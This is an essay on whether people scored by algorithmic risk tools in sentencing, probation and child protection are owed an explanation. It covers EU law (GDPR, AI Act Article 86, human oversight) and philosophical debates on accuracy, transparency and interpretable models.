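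The ruling did less for Ewert himself. The court found that the service had failed to check the tools for bias, not that they were biased. It declared that the service had breached its duty, but it rejected his constitutional claims and did not order the service to stop using the tools or to reassess him. The duty still has an advantage over a right of access, because it applies even if no prisoner has spotted an error.

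### Reasons for the decision

Rights under the GDPR are strongest when no human takes part in a decision. The AI Act's right to an explanation, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, also applies when an official makes the decision "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

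A contributor to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research project, argues that the right in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. That seems right for credit, but the article could matter more in criminal justice, where officials usually make the final decision and the GDPR often does not apply.

Article 86 mainly offers the reasons for the decision. A prisoner might learn that a parole board refused release because of a recent assault and a high risk score, and that the score strongly influenced the decision. The article does not clearly entitle the prisoner to know which facts made the score high. They would also have to see the inputs to find an error.

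Its wording may also leave a gap at sentencing. The right applies against the "deployer", the body that uses the system, and covers decisions the deployer takes. But a probation service runs the tool and advises the judge, who passes sentence. The service could argue that it made no decision, and the court that it never used the system. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap for credit scores in SCHUFA and may have to do so again here. EU and national law can also restrict the right.

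### Having a human decide

The GDPR prohibits purely automated decisions with significant effects, except when a contract or consent permits them or a law authorises them. When a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can still insist on human involvement, give their side and contest the result. The directive on criminal justice has a similar prohibition. Its main exception is for decisions authorised by a law that gives people at least the right to human intervention.

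The AI Act also bans the use of AI systems to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests only on profiling or on an assessment of their personality. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, an article in a Dutch law journal, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) conclude that the ban would cover a reoffending tool such as OxRec if no human made the final judgment.

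The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems that remain legal. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. This requirement is the clearest legal recognition that officials need an explanation of the tool. It gives nothing directly to the person scored, but a probation officer who knew how often people with each score reoffended would be better able to question a strange result.

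A human decision-maker is a weak safeguard if, like the Dutch probation officers, that person has no way to recognise a mistake.

### Which scores the AI Act covers

The Act's high-risk rules apply to an exhaustive list of uses, and an agency cannot take a system off the list by adding a human reviewer, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Developers can exempt some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, such as those that produce personal risk scores. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines are a draft with no timetable for adoption and will not be binding even when final.

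Tools that help law-enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending are on the list. Child protection is not named, and the entries that come closest fit it badly:

| Use on the list | Would it cover a child-protection score? |
|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services | Perhaps, if the tool decides which families get support; it is a poor fit for a decision to investigate |
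| Sorting emergency calls | Only if the hotline counts as an emergency service |
| Assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime | Close in substance, but the entry is for law-enforcement authorities |
| Helping judicial authorities | Possibly, if a family court used the score to assess the facts |

On this reading, a European agency could use a score to choose which families to investigate without meeting the high-risk rules. That would be strange, since a tool that ranks applicants for a housing benefit might have to meet them. But a court could read one of the entries more broadly and apply the rules to such scores.

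There is also a dispute over whether the older tools are AI. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce predictions or other output. The Dutch justice inspectorate decided that OxRec qualifies because its developers fitted the formula to Swedish prisoners' records, which the inspectorate regarded as a form of machine learning. It decided that three points-based tools for sexual offences do not, because people had devised their scoring rules.

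Bijlsma and colleagues find the first conclusion arguable and the reasoning for the second unconvincing. OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. Researchers choose which facts the formula will include, and the method only sets their weights. More complex systems can identify separate risk groups, such as young people with many convictions. But some simple spam filters also only set weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call those machine learning. The Act's exception for rules written by humans seems to be meant for things like database filters. The sexual-offence tools don't work like that, and their rules also came from statistical research.

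If fitting weights to data is enough to meet the Act's definition, the Act may cover a great deal of ordinary statistics, including predictions of which students will drop out. If it isn't, scores that can affect a person's freedom fall outside the Act, even though it lists this use as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines on the definition tend to support the broad reading, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

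The definition also covers only machines. An official who adds up the points on paper is not using an AI system, though software that adds up the same points might be one. This distinction makes little sense from the scored person's perspective, because a wrong weight does the same damage whether it came from Cox regression, a neural network or a committee.

### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It kept the ban on predicting crime from profiling alone.

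| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | 2 February 2025 |
| The Act's general start date | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk classification, human oversight and the duty to inform people, for uses on the list | 2 December 2027 |
| Final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

It is unclear where the right to an explanation belongs in this table. Before the amendment, the Sozialministerium (2025), Austria's social affairs ministry, told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains the right, which is in Article 86. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so whether a person could claim an explanation today is open to dispute.

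The wait may be longer for older tools. The amended text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* applies the Act to high-risk systems that were in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the Dutch probation service repairs OxRec and brings it back before December 2027, it could argue that it has until 2030 to comply. This encourages agencies to finish their redesigns early, but it also discourages them from improving the tools afterwards.

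### What parents may see

Parents in the EU have an advantage over defendants because the GDPR generally applies to child-protection agencies, which are not usually criminal-justice authorities. A parent can ask for the personal data an agency holds, and under the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that should include any score the agency has produced. Whether the parent can also demand an explanation of the score depends on how strongly the agency relies on it. The GDPR's preamble says that purely automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child, so an agency that decided by score alone would have a weak legal case.

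Explaining a family's score can also reveal private information about other people. If a mother learns that her child's score would fall sharply without her partner's records, she has learned something about her partner. The records may also point to the neighbour who called the hotline. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority or court must weigh such conflicts case by case. That is fair to everyone involved, but it takes longer than the minutes in which officials decide whether to visit a family.

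American parents have weaker legal rights to an explanation. States that accept federal child-protection grants must tell people what they are accused of when an investigator first makes contact, and must let them appeal a finding of abuse or neglect. These states must keep the records confidential but may show them to the people a report concerns. None of these rules mentions risk scores. In 2022, Sally Ho and Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that families in Allegheny County and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores.

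The right to appeal comes too late to help with a screening score, because it applies to the investigator's findings and the score affects the earlier decision about whether to investigate. If the case reaches court, a parent's lawyer can ask for the agency's records, but a judge may well decide that an old hotline score has no bearing on whether the child is safe now.

Agencies can defend visiting a family before explaining its score, because a visit is not a punishment and arguing over the score first might mean reaching a baby too late. But they could explain the score afterwards without delaying the visit, telling the parents which records counted and letting them correct any errors. Corrections would matter the next time someone called about the family. Tools of this kind count past contact with the agency, so an investigation that began with a wrong entry can raise the next score.

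## Arguments over whether an explanation is owed

The EU gives some people a right to an explanation, but philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether anyone ought to have one. Some think officials may use a score nobody can explain as long as it is accurate. Others think a person facing prison or the loss of a child is owed an explanation even if the score is accurate.

### Tested accuracy instead of an explanation

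The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI need not be explainable, because trials can show that a treatment works long before anyone understands it. His examples included aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium, which steadies people's moods for reasons that are still uncertain. A convincing theory can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed they were wrong. London concluded that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths.

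*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, replies that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. A more accurate system doesn't help anyone if clinicians ignore it.

London's argument is harder to apply to courts and child protection than to medicine. A patient usually wants what the doctor wants and can refuse treatment, but a defendant can't refuse a sentence, and the state owes him a justification for it. If a mother asks why officials are taking her child and hears only that children with this score often go into care, she has been given no reason she can dispute. London's defenders could reply that a child wrongly taken from home suffers just as much when the official gives good reasons, so the mother should want whichever procedure makes the fewest mistakes.

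That reply works only if someone can count the mistakes. Counting how many criminal sentences were right is harder than counting how many hospital patients recover, because it requires first deciding what sentences are for. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argued in 2024 that the obvious ways of measuring whether an algorithm sentences better than a judge are implausible, and that the more plausible ones are very hard to apply. Even a perfect prediction of reoffending would not determine how much punishment someone deserves.

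*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that using an opaque system can violate this duty. On this view, an official could wrong a family by failing to consider its case properly, even if the score was right and the family never asked about it.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, objects to London's view on its own terms, arguing that an accurate tool doesn't guarantee accurate decisions because a person has to use it. In one experiment he describes, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without help (55.5%), because they usually kept their first answer when the AI disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters judged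 job applications. Those with an AI that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

These results show that an agency should test its officials and its tool together. They don't show that explanations would help, and the volunteers who predicted reoffending mostly did no better when given explanations. London also wanted trials to compare each system with ordinary practice, and doctors to use it only for the task tested. Few risk scores meet that standard. The Colorado trial came close, but the Wisconsin court let judges use COMPAS at sentencing, a purpose its developers had not designed it for.

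### The double standard

Judges can give reasons for a sentence, but they may be mistaken about what influenced them. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people who assess the risk of reoffending often rely on hunches and personal impressions, then produce tidy reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues therefore think it is a double standard to demand the inner workings of a tool when nobody asks a judge to describe the brain processes behind a decision.

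They still want tools to provide the kind of explanation that people give one another, which picks out the few considerations that mattered most. They object to proposals like one from a House of Lords committee in 2018, which would have delayed the use of some AI systems until they could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Such a rule could keep a more accurate tool out of the courts for failing to meet a standard that judges don't meet either.

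Experiments that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues published in 2022 suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. A report on this research in The Psychologist points out that the case for accepting an opaque algorithm depends on the algorithm being more accurate, which has to be shown with clear evidence in each field.

Van Wingerden and Plesničar's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* describes a similar argument about sentencing by the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao, who thinks we should compare computers with what courts do now, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. Van Wingerden and Plesničar reply that we can't recognise an improvement without some idea of what we are trying to achieve. For example, a tool might make sentences more consistent but harsher for young defendants. Whether that is an improvement depends on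 how much a defendant's youth should count, and current practice can't settle that.

Unlike a tool, a judge can also answer a lawyer's objections at the hearing. An appeal court can hold the judge to the stated reasons, even if they were not the real motive. If a judge says that a long record justifies a sentence, the court can check whether the record is long and whether the law allows it to count that much. A formula treats identical records more consistently than any judge does, but a defendant can't change its score by arguing that his case is unusual.

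A tool's errors can also reach more people than one official's. A judge's prejudice affects the people in one courtroom, and a colleague may err in the opposite direction, but the Dutch probation software repeated the same mistakes across the whole probation service. This is a reason to inspect tools more closely than individual officials, though programmers can also correct a tool's mistake for everyone at once.

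Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard with the example of a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the plane's stability system, which pushed the nose down. An everyday explanation is that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, but investigators also needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, because engineers had to change that reliance. They argue that we can examine and alter an algorithm's design much more easily than a person's brain, and that this control makes us more responsible for it.

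The Dutch case supports them, because someone had to look at the code to find the swapped formulas, which the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues prefer would not have exposed.

Hill offers a different defence in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He thinks people are opaque in stable and familiar ways, whereas AI systems vary widely and change quickly, so they might discriminate in ways nobody expects. This is a good reason for caution about a new system that learns its own methods. It is less convincing for a points scale unchanged for ten years, because the scale may well be more predictable than the judge who reads it.

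The double-standard argument is also weakest for the tools that courts and hotlines mostly use. Zerilli and colleagues are mainly concerned with deep neural networks, whose workings even their designers can't follow, and they accept that simpler statistical models are easier to inspect. The company behind COMPAS could publish the weights its tool uses, which nobody could do for a judge's reasoning.

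### Contesting decisions and planning ahead

Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, follow them, and hold officials to account for mistakes. *The Right to Explanation* begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which Josef K. is arrested and eventually executed without learning the charge. He can neither show that the accusation is mistaken nor work out how he could have avoided it. Self-advocacy matters most in institutions that people can't avoid and that have power over their lives. Courts and child-protection agencies fit this description well.

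Vredenburgh thinks a general account of the rules is often enough. The Australian government, for example, used an algorithm to find people who had claimed too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits during the other six. The algorithm would treat them as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no work, so the government might wrongly send them a notice demanding money back. Once the method became public, people didn't need a personal explanation to see why their notices were wrong.

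A general explanation would have helped Glenn Rodríguez less, because he needed to know how much one wrong answer on his COMPAS form had raised his score. Vredenburgh accepts that people sometimes need more personal detail, and proposes free experts and advocates to help them use it. Without such help, a right to an explanation would mainly benefit people who could afford a lawyer.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron had made a related argument in 2008, based on the American right to due process, which generally entitles people to notice and a hearing before the government takes their liberty or property. She described how programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's computer system for public benefits. She proposed that such systems record the facts and rules behind every decision, and that hearing officers explain how far they relied on the computer. For a points tool,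 that record would list each answer and the points it added.

The argument from planning is weaker for risk scores than the argument from contesting mistakes. A driver who knows the speed limit can slow down, but a defendant can't become older before sentencing or undo a conviction, and a parent can't remove last year's reports. Planning around the inputs could even do harm. In Allegheny County, substance-abuse records slightly raise the score, so a mother who knew this might avoid treatment. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should tell people what actually causes good outcomes, not just which records the formula counts. That advice would help the mother, but a risk tool can't provide it because its weights don't identify causes.

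How much explanation people need also depends on why contesting a decision matters. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish its value for correcting errors from its value for respecting the person. If contesting matters only for correcting errors, a court could skip an explanation that would almost never reveal one. If it also matters for respect, the defendant should be able to answer the case against him even when his answer is unlikely to change the result. An approximate explanation might still help find errors, but it is hard to see how giving a defendant a plausible but false account of his score respects him.

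Two recent papers reject a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that for the most popular versions of the right, an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right. Rodríguez's case seems to be one of them. Nobody knows how many others there are, because a person who never sees an explanation has little chance of finding the mistake.

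Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that explanations help people advocate for themselves only if the explanations are true and someone else can check them. In open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover what matters along the way, requiring such explanations makes the decisions less accurate. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't justify a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust can still require a full one.

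This objection applies better to a judge's overall view of a defendant than to a risk score. A tool's inputs and weights are already fixed when it scores someone, so explaining the score afterwards can't make it less accurate. Legality also clearly matters in sentencing, however much or little an explanation helps defendants advocate for themselves.

### Models that people can read

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for important decisions, developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell whether his case is one of them. If it agreed in every case, the agency could use the explanation instead of the model.

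Rudin gave an example built from the Broward County records. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check them in a few seconds.

Rudin thinks this is possible because many formulas often fit the same data about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple. The evidence from child protection in Allegheny County and sentencing in Virginia supports her, since random forests were barely more accurate there than the simpler formulas. More generally, Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

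But these results come mainly from tables of recorded facts. Neural networks have a much larger advantage with images, speech and ordinary text. If a county wanted a tool to learn from the caller's own words, a short list of rules would probably miss a great deal. As a compromise, a language model could pick out facts from the call, and the screener could correct them before they went into a readable formula. The screener could catch a misheard injury, but the county would still lose any information that didn't fit the formula's list of facts.

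A formula can also be public but hard to follow. Allegheny's weighted sum uses 126 facts, too many for any screener to work through during a call. Rudin's three rules are much easier to follow.

Readable models can reveal problems that accuracy tests miss. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Fewer of those patients died because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who relied on the prediction might have sent them home. With a readable model, doctors can see the weight on asthma and question it.

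London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it for a different decision. That is true, but someone has to notice that the decision is different. The same problem can arise in child protection when a tool rates troubled families as low-risk because similar families got help in the past. Seeing that the tool lowers the risk score for an obvious danger would at least prompt somebody to ask why.

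Ryberg also questions whether a conflict between accuracy and transparency, where one exists, matters morally. A judge gains nothing from a slightly better prediction if the sentence stays the same, and the tiny gain in Virginia might well leave most sentences unchanged. In another chapter from 2022, he argues that a judge's duty to give reasons doesn't by itself settle whether the algorithm must be transparent. Supporters of transparency have to show that the purpose of giving reasons, such as letting a defendant appeal, also requires disclosing the formula. Loomis had an argument of that kind, but a defendant whose judge had ignored the score would not have one.

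### Explaining the decision instead of the tool

Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on the tool. A system that sorts letters by postcode needs no explanation, however complex it is, but an official who removes a child from their family must give reasons whatever tool was used.

Robbins also saw a dilemma in demanding explanations from AI. If officials already know which considerations justify a decision, developers can write them into ordinary rules and don't need a model that learns its own. If officials don't know, they can't judge whether the model's explanation is acceptable. This overstates the problem, because a judge may know that earlier convictions are a proper consideration and eye colour is not, without knowing how many points each conviction should add. A model can help set the points, and the judge can still check whether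 the considerations it uses are proper.

Buijsman also thinks the final decision is what officials must be able to explain. He would let opaque tools support officials if the officials could justify the decision without mentioning the tool, but he would not let such a tool make a decision that a human merely checks.

The difficult case is one where the score decides the outcome. A hotline team might be evenly split over a report, see a score of 19 that nobody can explain, and send an investigator because of it. The team could write down the worrying facts from the file and leave out the score. But those facts had not persuaded half the team, so the written reasons would be the kind of rationalisation that Zerilli and colleagues describe.

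The team could instead record that the score decided it, how often children with a score of 19 go into care, and why that risk justifies a visit. This might be enough for a visit, which is not a punishment and lets the team find out more, but it would be a poor reason for keeping someone in prison. The family also could not use such a record to check whether the 19 came from their own records or from those of a man who has nothing to do with them. So when the score decides the outcome, a proper explanation of the decision must also explain the score.

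In *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the probation inspectorate in England and Wales, McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) warn that probation officers may have to defend an AI tool's outputs without being able to fully explain them, and that responsibility for a harmful decision could become unclear. The officer followed the tool, the service bought it and the developer designed it, so each can blame another.

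An office could avoid much of this by using the score only as a prompt to reread the file. A team that saw a 19 would look for something it had missed. If it found three injuries described by three different doctors, those injuries would justify the visit, much as evidence found after an anonymous tip can justify an arrest. This fits Buijsman's proposal and may be close to how the Colorado teams used their scores.

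The drawback is that some high scores have no single striking cause. A child may have a score of 19 because of twenty small facts, none of which would persuade anyone on its own. If the team closes every such report, it loses part of what makes a statistical tool useful. If it investigates, it is relying on the score and should say so.

### Statistics about a group

Some objections to risk scores would remain even if every defendant received a perfect explanation. In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with only these numbers as evidence. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, which meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Most people still think it would be wrong to make him pay, even though the organisers can explain exactly where the figure came from.

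Eric Loomis made a similar complaint about COMPAS. One reply, which also applies to the Wisconsin court's caution about groups, is that judges generalise from similar people too. Another is that sentencing differs from the rodeo case because the court has already established guilt, so the score can affect only the sentence.

These replies address the doubt about evidence but not the doubt about punishment. On Virginia's drug worksheet, roughly 45% of people with more than 15 points had a new felony conviction within three years. If judges gave 100 of them longer sentences to prevent crime, about 55 would serve extra time even though they would not have been convicted of a new felony in that period. More accurate scores would reduce that number, but the rest would still serve extra time for crimes they had not yet committed.

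As a compromise, many legal systems let the crime set the limits of a fair sentence and use the risk of reoffending to help choose a point within them. A high-risk defendant then gets no more than his crime deserves, and a low-risk one gets less. This is a reasonable defence of using scores to divert people from prison, but only if the limits are narrow. If a crime can bring anything from probation to seventeen years, the prediction could still determine most of the punishment.

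The philosopher Renée Jorgensen made a more specific objection in 2022. She allows some statistical prediction in criminal justice, but argues that people must be able to know which facts will count against them and to avoid those facts through their own choices. On this view, a court may count earlier convictions more readily than age, sex or a poor neighbourhood. If a 20-year-old were given an explanation of his score, he could see that nine of his points came from his age. That would help him make the objection but would not resolve it, because his age would still count against him.

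The objection is weaker at the hotline, where the purpose is to protect a child, not to punish a parent. An agency may reasonably visit a family because similar families have often been in trouble, just as a doctor may test a patient because of a family history. But taking the child away requires evidence about that child's own home. If the agency visits and finds the home safe, it can't use the high score in place of that evidence.
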